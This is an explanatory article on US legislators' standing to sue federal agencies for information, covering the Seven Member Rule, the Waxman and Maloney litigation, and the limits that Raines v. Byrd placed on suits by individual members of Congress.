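# Legislators' standing to sue executive agencies for information

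## How do legislators get information from agencies, and when can they go to court?

Members of the United States Congress depend on federal agencies for much of what they know about the government. They use agency records and answers to draft laws, see how existing laws work in practice, and help constituents who are stuck in an agency's process. Agencies provide most of this information without dispute. When an agency refuses, a member may consider suing. The first obstacle in court is usually standing, the requirement that a plaintiff in federal court show a concrete injury to itself, caused by the defendant, that a court can remedy.

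The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations, but the Supreme Court treats the power of inquiry as part of the "legislative Powers" that Article I gives to Congress. The leading case is *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). A Senate committee was investigating why the Attorney General had failed to bring certain prosecutions after the Teapot Dome scandal, and his brother, a private citizen, refused to testify. The Court sided unanimously with the Senate. It reasoned that a legislature cannot legislate wisely without information and needs some way to compel disclosure because mere requests often fail.

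The Court reaffirmed this in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a dispute over House subpoenas for President Trump's personal financial records, but told lower courts to examine subpoenas for a President's private papers more closely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), that extra scrutiny appears to apply only to presidential records. An inquiry into an ordinary agency need only serve a legislative purpose, and almost any subject on which Congress could pass a law qualifies.

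Each house of Congress holds the power in these cases. The House and the Senate have delegated it to their committees by rule, but neither has delegated it to members acting alone.

### Four ways of asking

Any member of Congress can write to an agency for information, and the agency decides whether to answer. In *Murphy v. Department of the Army* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote that every member is "entitled to request" information needed for legislative work. But the Army had voluntarily given a congressman its memorandum, and the court was deciding only whether the Army then had to release the same document to the public. Rapallo (2026), in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress*, points out that the court did not address what happens when an agency refuses a member's request.

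The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions guide the executive branch, concluded in *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight* (2017) that agencies may choose whether to respond to individual members. Under the opinion, the executive must try to accommodate a request only if it comes from a chamber, a committee or a chair. Charles Grassley, the Republican who then chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, called the opinion erroneous in a statement in the Congressional Record (2017). He held up the President's nominee to head OLC until the White House promised to do its best to answer individual members of either party.

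The executive branch has softened its tone toward requests from individual members of Congress, but its legal position has hardly changed. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Requests by Individual Members of Congress for Executive Branch Information* (2019) endorses giving members' letters "due weight and sympathetic consideration". A letter from an individual member still creates no duty to negotiate, however, and an agency may decline if answering would be too burdensome, reveal confidential material or slow its replies to committees. Rapallo (2026), a former Democratic staff director of the House oversight committee, is therefore only partly right to say in *How the Senate Should Use the AG Nomination to Reclaim Congress’s Authority* that the White House abandoned the earlier opinion.

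A subpoena is a binding order to produce documents or testify, and the majority party controls it. A committee can vote to issue one, or the chair can issue one alone if the committee has delegated that power. For decades after the McCarthy era, House chairs issued subpoenas only after a vote or with the agreement of the ranking member, the committee's senior member from the minority party. After Republicans took the House in 1995, they let Dan Burton, chair of the oversight committee, issue subpoenas alone, and he issued more than 1,000. The practice spread, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the vast majority of House committees now let the chair issue subpoenas alone, while in the Senate only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair do so without the ranking member's consent.

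Enforcing a subpoena also depends on the majority. If an official defies one, the House or Senate can vote to refer the matter for criminal prosecution, but the Justice Department claims discretion over whether to prosecute and is unlikely to do so when the President directed the refusal. A civil suit is another option, but it generally needs the majority's approval too. Each house also has an old power to arrest and detain people who obstruct it, but neither seems to have used it to enforce a subpoena since the 1930s.

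Congress has written some rights to information into statutes, and whoever a statute names can exercise them. Some provisions require agencies to disclose specific things "upon request of any Member of Congress", as the Congressional Research Service's *Site Visits, Information Gathering, and Oversight by Members of Congress* (2025) notes. The Seven Member Rule, 5 U.S.C. § 2954, applies to a much wider range of information. It lets seven members of the House oversight committee, or five of its Senate counterpart, request information from agencies. Since 2019, Congress has also repeatedly forbidden the Department of Homeland Security to spend money on keeping members out of certain immigration detention facilities.

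Finally, a member can file a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets any person request agency records, subject to nine exemptions. The member does not need approval from a committee or party leader.

Members of the minority party rely on letters, statutory rights and FOIA because they lack the votes for a subpoena. Rapallo argues that this obstacle is political, not legal, since any committee member may move for a subpoena and the motion sometimes passes. Representative Summer Lee won such a vote, over the chair's opposition, for the Justice Department's files on the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Such wins are rare, and they are least likely when the President's party also controls the chamber, because the majority is then least willing to embarrass an agency.

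Courts have also been unwilling to help legislators who lack the votes to authorize a request. Feinstein's *Agencies' Responsibilities to Inform Congress* cites *Leach v. Resolution Trust Corp.* (1994), in which a ranking member sued for agency documents. A federal district judge dismissed the suit, pointing to the member's failure to persuade colleagues to authorize the request. Because a court cannot enforce a letter requesting information, a minority member who wants to sue needs a statute that grants a right to the information and standing to rely on it.

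### What standing requires

Standing derives from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". The modern test comes from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Participation in Litigation* breaks it into three elements:

1. The plaintiff has suffered, or is about to suffer, an injury that is concrete (real, though it may be intangible) and particularized (it affects the plaintiff in a personal way).
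2. The injury is traceable to the conduct that the plaintiff says is unlawful.
3. A favorable decision would redress it.

Suppose a woman who lives below a dam files a FOIA request for the Army's inspection report, and the Army refuses. She has suffered what lawyers call an informational injury, because she was denied a record she believes the statute entitles her to. The Army caused the injury by refusing, and a judge can remedy it by ordering the Army to release the report. She does not have to show that the dam is unsafe or that she would do anything useful with the report. The D.C. Circuit's *Maloney v. Murphy* (2020), a case about the Seven Member Rule, collects the precedents on this point, under which a requester's reasons are irrelevant to standing. The Supreme Court later ordered the *Maloney* judgment vacated, or cancelled, so it is no longer binding, but the older public-records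 cases it relied on still stand.

Her neighbor, who would also like to read the report but never asked for it, has no standing. Neither does a citizen whose only complaint is that the Army ignores disclosure laws. Courts call this a generalized grievance, because everyone has the same interest in seeing the government obey the law. But the number of people affected does not decide whether someone has standing. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let a group of voters sue for information about a political organization, even though many other voters lacked it too. The voters said the law required the commission to obtain and disclose that information.

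Judges defend standing rules as a way to keep courts out of disputes that should be settled through politics. The Supreme Court has said that the standing inquiry should be "especially rigorous" when a suit would require it to decide whether another branch acted unconstitutionally. A legislator who sues an agency for documents is not always asking for such a ruling, but judges have been wary of these suits because they ask a court to settle a dispute between the other two branches.

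Standing concerns only whether this plaintiff is a proper person to bring this case. When judges consider it, they assume that the plaintiff is right about everything else. The woman below the dam also needs a cause of action, which is a legal basis for asking a court for a remedy, and FOIA gives her one by providing for suits. The court then turns to the merits and decides whether the law requires the Army to release the report. If the report falls under one of the nine exemptions, she loses even though she had standing.

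These questions can more easily have different answers when legislators sue. Under the Seven Member Rule, agencies "shall" submit the information, but the rule does not mention lawsuits. In *Maloney* the government argued that the members lacked standing, that the statute gave them no cause of action, and that it did not cover the records they wanted. It also invoked equitable discretion, a doctrine under which a court may decline a legislator's suit because the dispute belongs in Congress. The D.C. Circuit decided only the standing question, in the members' favor. Had that ruling stood, the members would still have had to argue the other three issues.

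### The courts in Washington

Most of these cases are litigated in Washington, D.C., because federal law lets a plaintiff sue an agency where it has its headquarters. A FOIA requester anywhere in the country may also choose to sue there. A separate statute gives the federal district court in Washington jurisdiction over the Senate's suits to enforce its subpoenas. As a result, a small set of judges has made much of the law on legislators and agency information.

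A case begins before a single judge of the district court. The loser can appeal to the D.C. Circuit, where a panel of three judges normally decides. The court may then rehear the case en banc, with all its active judges sitting. The Supreme Court can review the result, but it chooses its cases and turns most away. A panel's ruling binds the district court and later panels of the D.C. Circuit until the en banc court or the Supreme Court displaces it. Judges elsewhere in the country may find the ruling persuasive but need not follow it.

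In *Committee on the Judiciary v. McGahn*, a House committee sued Donald McGahn, a former White House Counsel, after he defied a subpoena to testify. A panel of the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case, reasoning that courts cannot resolve a dispute between Congress and the executive until someone outside the government is harmed. In 2020 the full court, sitting en banc, reversed and held that the committee had standing. The panel then dismissed the case again, this time holding that the House had no cause of action because Congress had created one by statute only for the Senate. The full court vacated that ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, but the parties settled before it decided whether the House has a cause of action, and McGahn gave a closed-door interview. According to the Congressional Research Service, the en banc ruling on standing remains in force.

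### Harm to the member or harm to Congress

The committee in *McGahn* sued on behalf of the House over an institutional injury, which is harm to the powers of a legislature as a body, shared by all its members. An individual member generally cannot sue over this kind of injury. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six members argued that a law letting the President cancel spending items had weakened Congress. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because any such loss fell on all members equally.

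In legislators' suits, a personal injury is harm to something the individual legislator is entitled to. The standard example is *Powell v. McCormack* (1969). After voters re-elected Adam Clayton Powell Jr. to the House, the House refused to seat him and stopped his salary. No other representative lost a seat or salary, and the Supreme Court let Powell's suit go ahead.

An agency's refusal to give legislators information can resemble both a personal injury and an injury to Congress. Suppose seven committee members ask an agency for records under a statute that names them, and the agency refuses. Those seven don't get the records they requested, while colleagues who never asked have lost nothing. Yet the seven could make the request only because they sit on the committee, and they wanted the records for its work. Judges disagree about which of these facts should count, and in particular about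 whether an injury can be personal when it concerns official duties.

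## What does the Seven Member Rule entitle legislators to?

The seven committee members in that example would rely on 5 U.S.C. § 2954, a one-sentence statute. It requires an executive agency to submit any information on a matter within the oversight committee's jurisdiction if the committee or any seven of its members (five in the Senate) request it. Legislators and agencies have disagreed since at least 2001 over how much information the statute covers, and no appeals court has decided the question.

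### The text

The committees have changed names repeatedly, and the statute still uses old ones. The U.S. Code (2023) refers to the House "Committee on Government Operations" and the Senate "Committee on Governmental Affairs", which are now the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The mismatch has not mattered in practice. In *Maloney v. Murphy*, the government accepted that § 2954 gave members of the renamed House committee a right to information.

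Only members of those two committees count toward the threshold, and a representative who leaves the oversight committee can no longer make requests under the rule. The seven may come from the majority, the minority or both. The D.C. Circuit regarded the number as a safeguard, because a member with an eccentric or harassing request must first persuade six colleagues to sign it. According to Just Security's *The Epstein Files and the Seven Member Rule*, the House committee has 21 minority members and the Senate committee has seven, so the minority in either house can reach the threshold by itself.

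The duty applies to an "Executive agency", which the Code defines as an executive department, a government corporation or an independent establishment. The President and private companies are not agencies, but members can ask for the information that agencies hold about companies. In the dispute that led to *Maloney*, members wanted financial reports that President Trump's hotel company had filed with its landlord, the General Services Administration (GSA).

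The words "shall submit" require the agency to answer, whereas it could decline to answer an ordinary letter. FOIA similarly says that an agency that receives a proper request "shall make the records promptly available", but it covers "records", while § 2954 covers "information". A FOIA requester can get existing documents but cannot make an official explain anything. Members have treated the Seven Member Rule as going further. In the early 2000s, ten of them used it to ask the Food and Drug Administration for a briefing on the clinical trial histories of witnesses who were due to testify at hearings. No court has decided whether an agency must provide that kind of answer.

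The information must relate to "any matter within the jurisdiction of the committee". Under House rules, the House committee's jurisdiction includes government management and accounting, the efficiency of government operations, federal procurement, and public information and records, among other subjects. The Senate committee's is similar. Few agency activities fall outside these subjects, and members have used the rule on topics as different as power-plant emissions and Medicare. Because each chamber defines its committees' jurisdiction in its own rules, the House or Senate could narrow or widen the right without amending the statute.

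Section 2954 has no deadline, so members set their own. In early March 2004, for example, a group led by Representative Henry Waxman gave the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) until March 26. The statute has no penalty for an agency that refuses, and it does not mention courts.

Section 2954 also has no exceptions, whereas FOIA has nine. The section just before it in the Code, which requires agencies to attach cost estimates to certain proposals they send to Congress, exempts the Central Intelligence Agency by name. The contrast is evidence that § 2954 covers the CIA, but weak evidence, because Congress wrote the two provisions 28 years apart. Even without a statutory exception, an agency may have constitutional grounds for withholding information, such as the President's privilege over conversations with close advisers.

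### A replacement for 128 reports

Congress passed the law in May 1928 to cut paperwork. By then it had enacted 128 requirements for agencies to send it periodic reports. In its report on the bill, the House committee complained that preparing them wasted the departments' labor and filled Congress's files with useless paper. The Act repealed all 128 requirements and replaced them with the right to request information when legislators wanted it.

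When the right was created, the House committee had 21 members, 13 from the majority and eight from the minority, so the minority could use it if all but one of its members signed. The committee has since doubled in size but the threshold is still seven, so a third of the minority is now enough.

The D.C. Circuit took these numbers as evidence that Congress meant to empower legislators outside the majority. It added that one party had controlled the House for 32 of the 38 years between 1895 and 1933. The court thought a Congress used to such long one-party control would hardly have expected the minority to wait until it won the House and could issue subpoenas.

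It is less clear how much the minority can ask for, because the committee reports on the bill support two readings of "any information". On the broad reading, the words have their ordinary meaning, and members can ask for anything within the committee's jurisdiction. On the narrow reading, Congress preserved access only to what the abolished reports used to contain. The government argued for the narrow reading in the hotel case. None of the 128 reports had covered the lease information the members wanted, so on this view GSA owed them nothing.

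The narrow reading relies on a sentence in the House report, where the committee explained that it had added the provision to protect the House's right to "any of the information contained in the reports proposed to be abolished". If that was the whole purpose, the rule has little use today, because agencies created after 1928, including GSA (created in 1949), never filed any of those reports.

Defenders of the broad reading can point to the text and to another sentence that appears in both the House and Senate reports. The committees wrote that a legislator who wants information on a particular subject can better secure it through a request "so framed as to bring out the special information desired". That sentence does not tie requests to the old reports. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because it refers to a request by "an individual Member or committee", and the statute gives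 an individual member no right. The committees may have been describing the ordinary practice of writing to agencies.

Congress did not clarify the point when it recodified the statute in 1966. The revision notes in the U.S. Code describe the changes as updated names, standard definitions and matters of style. According to Just Security, today's Supreme Court is unlikely to let legislative history override the statute's words.

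### Census data and Medicare costs

In the decades before 2002, only two judicial decisions mentioned the rule, and the people seeking documents in those cases had relied on FOIA. Members and agencies seem to have settled their disputes by negotiation, even in controversies as heated as the savings and loan crisis and the Whitewater affair, which concerned the Clintons' property investments.

Democrats on the House committee, led by Waxman, used the rule often in the first years of George W. Bush's presidency. They asked the Environmental Protection Agency for its modeling of power-plant emissions, and asked the Department of Homeland Security how it had helped track down Democratic state lawmakers during a dispute in the Texas legislature. Two other requests led to lawsuits.

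*Waxman v. Evans* concerned the 2000 census, which had missed millions of people. The Census Bureau calculated figures adjusted for the undercount, but its parent, the Commerce Department, refused to release them. Sixteen committee members sued in federal district court in Los Angeles. According to Public Citizen (2002), the advocacy group that represented them, the government argued that the statute did not mean what it said, and that even if it did, the court had discretion not to enforce it.

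In January 2002 Judge Lourdes Baird rejected both arguments and ordered the department to release the data. She adopted the broad reading, holding that the statute's plain language requires an agency to submit "all information requested of it" on any matter within the committee's jurisdiction. She also refused to use her discretion to dismiss the case. Judges usually invoke that discretion to stay out of Congress's affairs, but Baird thought that doing so here would be "meddling" in them because it would nullify what Congress had intended. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Judge orders government to release adjusted census figures* (2002) that the Commerce Department had asked her to reconsider. The case later went to appeal.

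The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case together with a FOIA suit that two legislators had brought in Oregon for the same data. According to Public Citizen's *Waxman v. Evans*, the FOIA requesters won, which left the members' own suit without a purpose. In a short order, *Waxman v. Evans* (2002), the Ninth Circuit declared the case moot, vacated Baird's judgment and told the lower court to dismiss the suit. This is standard practice when a case becomes moot by chance during an appeal, and the judges expressed no view on her reasoning.

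The order nonetheless erased the only judgment that had enforced the rule. Judge Douglas Ginsburg could therefore write in 2020, dissenting from the D.C. Circuit's *Maloney* decision, that the statute had been "never successfully invoked in litigation". That is accurate of surviving judgments, though Baird had ruled for the members.

The other lawsuit, *Waxman v. Thompson*, concerned the cost of a Medicare law that Congress passed in November 2003. The administration later projected a cost of $534 billion over ten years, $134 billion more than the Congressional Budget Office had estimated. Medicare's chief actuary, Richard Foster, said that the higher projection was known before the final votes and that the program's administrator, Tom Scully, had told him it could not be made public. Foster feared for his job, but Scully denied threatening to fire him.

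Waxman and other committee members requested Foster's estimates under the Seven Member Rule. HHS Secretary Tommy Thompson answered that they had "no right" to the material because it was exempt from mandatory disclosure rules, but § 2954 contains no exemptions. HHS supplied eight pages of cost information. The members found this insufficient, according to California Healthline's *Nineteen House Democrats File Lawsuit To Force Release of CMS Medicare Law Cost Estimates*. They sued in May 2004, again in Los Angeles.

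Judge Margaret Morrow dismissed the case in July 2006 because the members lacked standing, so she never decided what the rule covers. *Do Seven Members of Congress Have Article III Standing to Sue the Executive Branch?* (2022), by the law professor Bradford Mank, sets out her reasoning. Morrow accepted that people generally suffer an injury when an agency withholds information that a statute entitles them to. But these plaintiffs had the right only because they held seats in Congress. They had also alleged that the refusal impaired their ability to judge whether legislation was needed. In her view, this effectively conceded that they wanted the estimates for their legislative duties rather than for any private purpose. She therefore considered the injury institutional and concluded that individual members could not sue over it.

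Morrow found the closest precedent in *Walker v. Cheney* (2002), in which the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, sued Vice President Cheney for records of an energy policy group. A district judge in Washington held that the Comptroller General had no personal stake, since he was seeking the records for Congress and would have lost his claim if he retired. No house or committee of Congress had issued a subpoena in either dispute. Morrow thought the proper route was for the committee to subpoena the Medicare estimates and, if HHS defied the subpoena, ask the full House to approve a lawsuit. Minority members could not take either step alone.

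The two Los Angeles rulings are consistent. Baird decided what the statute requires, while Morrow decided whether members could sue over a refusal, a question she believed no federal court had yet addressed. Because hers is a district court ruling, it binds no other judge. Mank, who agrees with her, describes *Maloney* as the first case in which a federal appeals court decided the substance of members' standing under § 2954.

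Some requests have succeeded without a lawsuit. Just Security reports that members used the rule to get the State Department to release unredacted emails between former Secretaries of State Colin Powell and Hillary Clinton. In January 2017, GSA released records about the hotel lease under the rule, but it refused a further request after Trump became President, and the members sued.

### Agency policy and the House majority

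In its July 2017 letter refusing the members' request, GSA repeated the position in OLC's 2017 opinion that individual members cannot conduct oversight unless their chamber, or one of its committees or subcommittees, has specifically delegated that power to them. The D.C. Circuit noted that the letter did not mention § 2954.

This was a weak basis for refusing. The opinion did not address § 2954, and its reasoning arguably helps the members. A law that both houses passed and that gives seven members of a named committee a right to information looks much like a specific delegation. According to Just Security, OLC's 2019 opinion did not acknowledge the Seven Member Rule either.

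Agencies had long given chairs more than they gave other members. According to Just Security, that practice was extended to the Seven Member Rule in 2017, when GSA's acting administrator told a House committee that oversight requests now had to come from a chair. Members of both parties objected to the administration's approach. After Senator Grassley protested, the White House assured him in July 2017 that the OLC opinion "does not set forth Administration policy", but GSA still withheld the hotel records. The Democrats who had asked for those records relied on the statute and told GSA that administrations of both parties had honored such requests. GSA's release of lease records in January 2017 supports that claim, at least for GSA's own practice.

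After the administration changed in 2021, the executive branch released more documents but did not concede the legal question. Arnold & Porter's *Senate Democrats Invoke Rare Rule to Demand Epstein Files From DOJ* (2025) recounts that GSA gave the Democrats nonpublic hotel records after they had won the House majority and sent a new request. The Biden Justice Department still asked the Supreme Court to rule that members cannot sue under § 2954. As of 2026, no later opinion or announced policy is known to have replaced OLC's 2019 opinion.

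The House majority has made the rule harder to use. When Republicans took control in 2023, the House adopted a separate order, which has the same force as a House rule, requiring the oversight committee's chair to be one of the seven members on any request. It adopted the order again in 2025. Because House chairs can usually issue subpoenas alone, the rule now adds almost nothing to the majority's power and gives the minority no power of its own.

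Just Security argues that the order does not change an agency's duty, because one chamber cannot amend a statute alone. On that view, an agency that receives seven signatures must answer even if the chair has not signed. The order can still deter members, because the House may punish them for breaking its rules. The House has historically kept censure and reprimand for more serious offenses, but a member who signs a request without the chair takes some risk.

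The order will lapse in January 2027 unless the next House renews it. It does not apply to senators. In July 2025, Democrats on the Senate committee used their part of the statute to request the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein.

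## Why did Raines v. Byrd stop most suits by individual members of Congress?

Judge Morrow dismissed the Medicare suit in 2006 because she thought the U.S. Supreme Court's *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) required it. In *Raines*, six members of Congress challenged a budget law, and the case did not involve access to information. One of the six was Henry Waxman, who filed the Medicare suit seven years later. Judges start from *Raines* whenever a member sues the executive because it is the Supreme Court's only full ruling on whether individual members of Congress can sue over a loss of official power.

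### Lost votes and lost pay

Two older cases shaped the argument in *Raines*. In one, *Coleman v. Miller* (1939), Kansas legislators sued over a proposed child labor amendment to the federal Constitution. The state senate had split 20 to 20 on ratifying it, and the lieutenant governor, as presiding officer, broke the tie in favor. The 20 senators who had voted no, another senator and three representatives asked the Kansas Supreme Court to have the record show that the resolution had failed. They lost and took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court.

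By five votes to four, the justices held that the 20 senators had standing. If the lieutenant governor had no right to vote, the senators' votes had been enough to defeat the amendment, and state officials had treated those votes as worthless. That gave the senators a "plain, direct and adequate interest" in keeping their votes effective. They still lost the case. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the four who disagreed about standing, asked what claim these legislators had that every other Kansan lacked. He thought courts should leave disputes over legislative voting to legislatures.

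The other case, *Powell v. McCormack* (1969), involved a more ordinary injury. The House had excluded Adam Clayton Powell Jr. by 307 votes to 116 after an inquiry into his use of public funds. Before the U.S. Supreme Court could decide his suit, voters elected him again and the House seated him, so the defendants argued that nothing was left to decide. The Court disagreed because Powell still claimed the salary the House had withheld. It then ruled that the House could not exclude an elected member who met the Constitution's requirements of age, citizenship and residence. *Powell* offers little guidance on official power, since a congressman claiming unpaid salary is in much the same position as any other employee claiming it.

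### The D.C. Circuit lets members in

Neither case involved a member of Congress suing the executive over lost power, but the D.C. Circuit allowed such a suit in *Kennedy v. Sampson* (1974). Under the Constitution, a bill becomes law if the President neither signs nor returns it within ten days, unless Congress has adjourned and so prevented its return. The bill then dies in what is called a pocket veto, and Congress gets no chance to override it. President Nixon claimed to have pocket-vetoed a family medicine bill in December 1970, when Congress had gone home for a few days at Christmas. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had voted for the bill, sued, representing himself.

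The government conceded that Congress, or either house, could challenge the veto, but argued that Kennedy could not because any harm to him was merely derived from the harm to Congress. The judges agreed that his injury was derivative but thought it substantial. In their view, a plaintiff had to be injured but did not have to be the most directly injured. If the President's action reduced Congress's influence, it reduced each member's too. Kennedy could therefore sue without the other senators who had voted for the bill, and he won.

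In 1978, nine senators and 16 representatives sued because President Carter had given notice ending the defense treaty with Taiwan without the consent of Congress. A majority of the full D.C. Circuit accepted that they had standing but ruled for Carter on the merits in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). About two weeks later, the U.S. Supreme Court vacated that judgment and ordered the complaint dismissed in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), though no majority of the justices agreed on the reason.

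Standing for members was narrower in these years than the two cases suggest. Chief Judge Skelly Wright, who would have dismissed *Goldwater* for lack of standing, counted *Kennedy* as the only case in which the D.C. Circuit had held that a legislator had standing against the executive. The court had turned away a congressman who objected to CIA activities, for instance. Wright thought *Kennedy* covered only votes that a legislator had already cast and the executive had then deprived of legal effect. *Congress Goes to Court* (Arend and Lotrionte 2001) traces the court's changing approaches through *Riegle v. Federal Open Market Committee* (1981), when the court adopted equitable discretion as a ground for dismissing suits by members who had standing.

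In a 1985 dissent in *Barnes v. Kline*, a second pocket-veto case, Judge Robert Bork argued that courts should not let members of Congress sue over their official powers at all. If courts allowed those suits, he reasoned, they could not logically refuse similar suits by other officials. A President could sue when Congress overrode a veto, a cabinet officer could sue over an executive order, and a judge could sue over a law that narrowed the court's jurisdiction. Each step would move decisions from elected officials to judges. Bork wrote that members could already fight with hearings, budgets and elections, as they had for most of American history. The Supreme Court reached much the same result 12 years later in *Raines*.

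### The line item veto suit

The Line Item Veto Act, the law challenged in *Raines*, let the President sign a bill and then "cancel" individual spending items or tax benefits in it. Congress could restore an item by passing another bill, but the President could veto that bill, so restoring an item would probably take two-thirds of both houses. The Act itself authorized "any Member of Congress" to challenge its constitutionality in the federal district court in Washington, with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court.

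The Senate passed the Line Item Veto Act by 69 votes to 31 and the House by 232 to 177. On January 2, 1997, the day after it took effect, four senators, including Robert Byrd of West Virginia, and two representatives sued the Treasury Secretary and the White House budget director. All six had voted against the Act.

The six said the Act had injured them in their official capacities by changing the effect of their votes, taking away their role in repealing laws and shifting power to the President. Their brief gave the example of an appropriations bill that funds Project X. Before the Act, the bill would have become law in full or not at all. Afterwards, the President could sign the bill and cancel Project X, so a member who had supported the bill in exchange for the project could no longer count on getting it. The district judge accepted this as an injury and struck down the Act in April.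 The Supreme Court heard the case in May and ordered it dismissed in June, by seven votes to two.

### Why the members lost

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Court, contrasted the plaintiffs with Powell. The House had singled Powell out, whereas the Act reduced the power of all members and both houses equally. Powell had also lost something to which he was personally entitled, while the six plaintiffs had lost political power. Rehnquist reasoned that if one of them retired, the claim would pass to the member's successor. He concluded that the injury belonged in a sense to the seat, which a member arguably holds as a trustee for constituents.

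*Coleman* was a harder precedent because the Kansas senators' injury was also official. Rehnquist read it narrowly, writing that at most it lets legislators sue when they had enough votes to pass or defeat a particular measure and those votes were completely nullified. Byrd and his colleagues had their votes counted and "simply lost". They could also vote on every future appropriations bill, and a majority of Congress could repeal the Act or exempt a bill from it. Senator Kennedy's single vote would not obviously fit this reading of *Coleman*, but the Court noted the D.C. Circuit's cases without saying whether any survived.

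Rehnquist also cited the history of the Tenure of Office Act of 1867, which barred the President from removing certain officials without the Senate's consent. Andrew Johnson defied it and the House impeached him, but neither he nor the later Presidents who disliked the law went to court over it. The Supreme Court didn't address the issue until 1926, after a dismissed postmaster sued for his pay. Rehnquist saw nothing irrational in letting officials sue over such disputes between the branches, as some European constitutional courts do, but he thought the United States had chosen a smaller role for its judges.

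The Court also attached "some importance" to the fact that neither house had authorized the suit and both opposed it. It noted that Congress could still repeal the Act and that a person who lost money through a cancellation could still challenge it in court. New York City and other parties who had lost benefits soon did so, and the Court struck down the Act in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998). The Court did not say in *Raines* whether members could have sued if any of these circumstances had been different.

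The clause authorizing members to sue did not give them standing. In footnote 3 of *Raines*, the Court wrote that Congress cannot give a right to sue to someone who would otherwise lack standing under Article III. A statute can remove only prudential limits, which judges have adopted as good practice but the Constitution does not require. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Standing to Sue* makes the same distinction. The Court also wrote that such a clause makes unwanted conflict with Congress much less likely, but the clause helps only members who already have an injury.

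### Doubts on the Court

Justice David Souter agreed that the members should lose, though he found it "fairly debatable" whether their injury was personal and concrete enough. The Kansas senators had also lost only official voting power, he noted, so the official character of an injury could not always defeat standing. He ruled against the members because of the risk to the courts of joining a fight between the political branches near its height. A private plaintiff was certain to sue later, and judges could then rule with more distance from the fight.

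Souter's argument applies less well to a refused request for information. If an agency refuses a request from seven committee members, no private person will later be denied the same statutory right, because no private person has it. Someone might obtain the same documents under FOIA, as the requesters in the census case did, but FOIA has exemptions that the Seven Member Rule lacks. Souter also raised the possibility that a house of Congress could sue over some of its official powers, citing *McGrain v. Daugherty*, the 1927 case on Congress's power to compel testimony.

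Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought the injury was clear. The Constitution gives each member a vote on every bill before it becomes law, and the Act would produce shortened laws on which nobody had voted. He argued that if a citizen can sue when a state dilutes the weight of a vote, a legislator can sue when a statute takes a vote away. Stevens also doubted the historical evidence. Congress did not authorize suits for a declaratory judgment, in which a court simply states the parties' rights, until 1934, so it was not surprising that Johnson had not filed one in 1868. This is a good answer about Johnson, but it does not explain Rehnquist's example of President Ford, who brought no suit in the 1970s over a campaign finance law that limited his power of appointment.

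Justice Stephen Breyer, also dissenting, denied that the Constitution draws an absolute line between personal and official harm. The Court had heard cases in which a federal judge and a school board defended their official interests. He also thought Byrd's claim was stronger than the one in *Coleman*. The Kansas senators were disputing an amendment that 26 states had rejected and only five had ratified, whereas the Line Item Veto Act affected appropriations laws, which Congress passes regularly. Breyer did not see how the Court could dismiss the suit without overruling *Coleman*.

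Souter and Breyer were right that an injury's official character cannot by itself explain both *Coleman* and *Raines*. Bork's concern that such suits would be hard to limit is a better defense of the result. Almost any member who loses a vote can claim to have lost influence, and a court that accepted that claim would soon be asked to settle many disputes that Congress had already voted on. That defense is weaker when a member sues because an official withheld something specific that a law requires the official to provide.

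### The rule spreads

The D.C. Circuit first applied *Raines* in *Chenoweth v. Clinton* (1999), a suit by four representatives over the American Heritage Rivers Initiative. President Clinton had created the program by executive order, directing federal agencies to support local efforts to preserve historic rivers and the communities beside them. The representatives argued that he had denied them any vote on it, which they considered a worse injury than Byrd had suffered. The court thought their complaint about the balance of power was the same as Byrd's, and it noted that Congress could end the program by passing a law. Judge David Tatel, writing separately, thought the suit would also have failed under the D.C. Circuit's earlier cases, and that *Raines* had limited *Kennedy* only "to some extent".

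Members then argued that *Coleman* covered their suits. During the 1999 air war in Yugoslavia, the House rejected a declaration of war by 427 votes to 2 and split 213 to 213 on authorizing the air strikes, so that measure failed too. Congress also declined to order an immediate end to American involvement and voted to fund the operation. Thirty-one members sued, arguing that Clinton had nullified the votes against war by fighting anyway.

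In *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), the D.C. Circuit rejected the comparison with the Kansas senators, who had no legislative means of undoing a ratification. Congress, by contrast, could cut off money for the war or impeach the President. Later courts have relied most on the passage describing *Raines* as a decision about the "political self-help" available to members. Judge Tatel wrote that the court could have ruled on the war's legality if a plaintiff with standing had asked.

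Self-help is of limited use to a minority, because a law cutting off funds needs a majority in both houses, or two-thirds of each if the President vetoes it. But the D.C. Circuit considers what Congress could do, not what the plaintiffs could persuade it to do. Wright had explained in *Goldwater* that a member who cannot win over colleagues has suffered a political defeat caused by those colleagues. District judges in Washington followed *Campbell* when 32 House members challenged President George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and when ten challenged President Obama's use of force in Libya.

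In 2018, a judge in Washington ruled for about 200 members of Congress who seemed to have no legislative remedy. They had sued President Trump over foreign governments' dealings with his businesses, because the Constitution forbids certain officeholders to accept payments from foreign governments without the consent of Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, the judge reasoned that Trump had never asked for consent, so the members had had no vote to win or lose, and that no ordinary legislation would force him to ask. In *Blumenthal v. Trump* (2020), the D.C. Circuit disagreed and ordered the suit dismissed. The plaintiffs were not a majority of either house, so they could not have given or refused consent on Congress's behalf even if Trump had asked.

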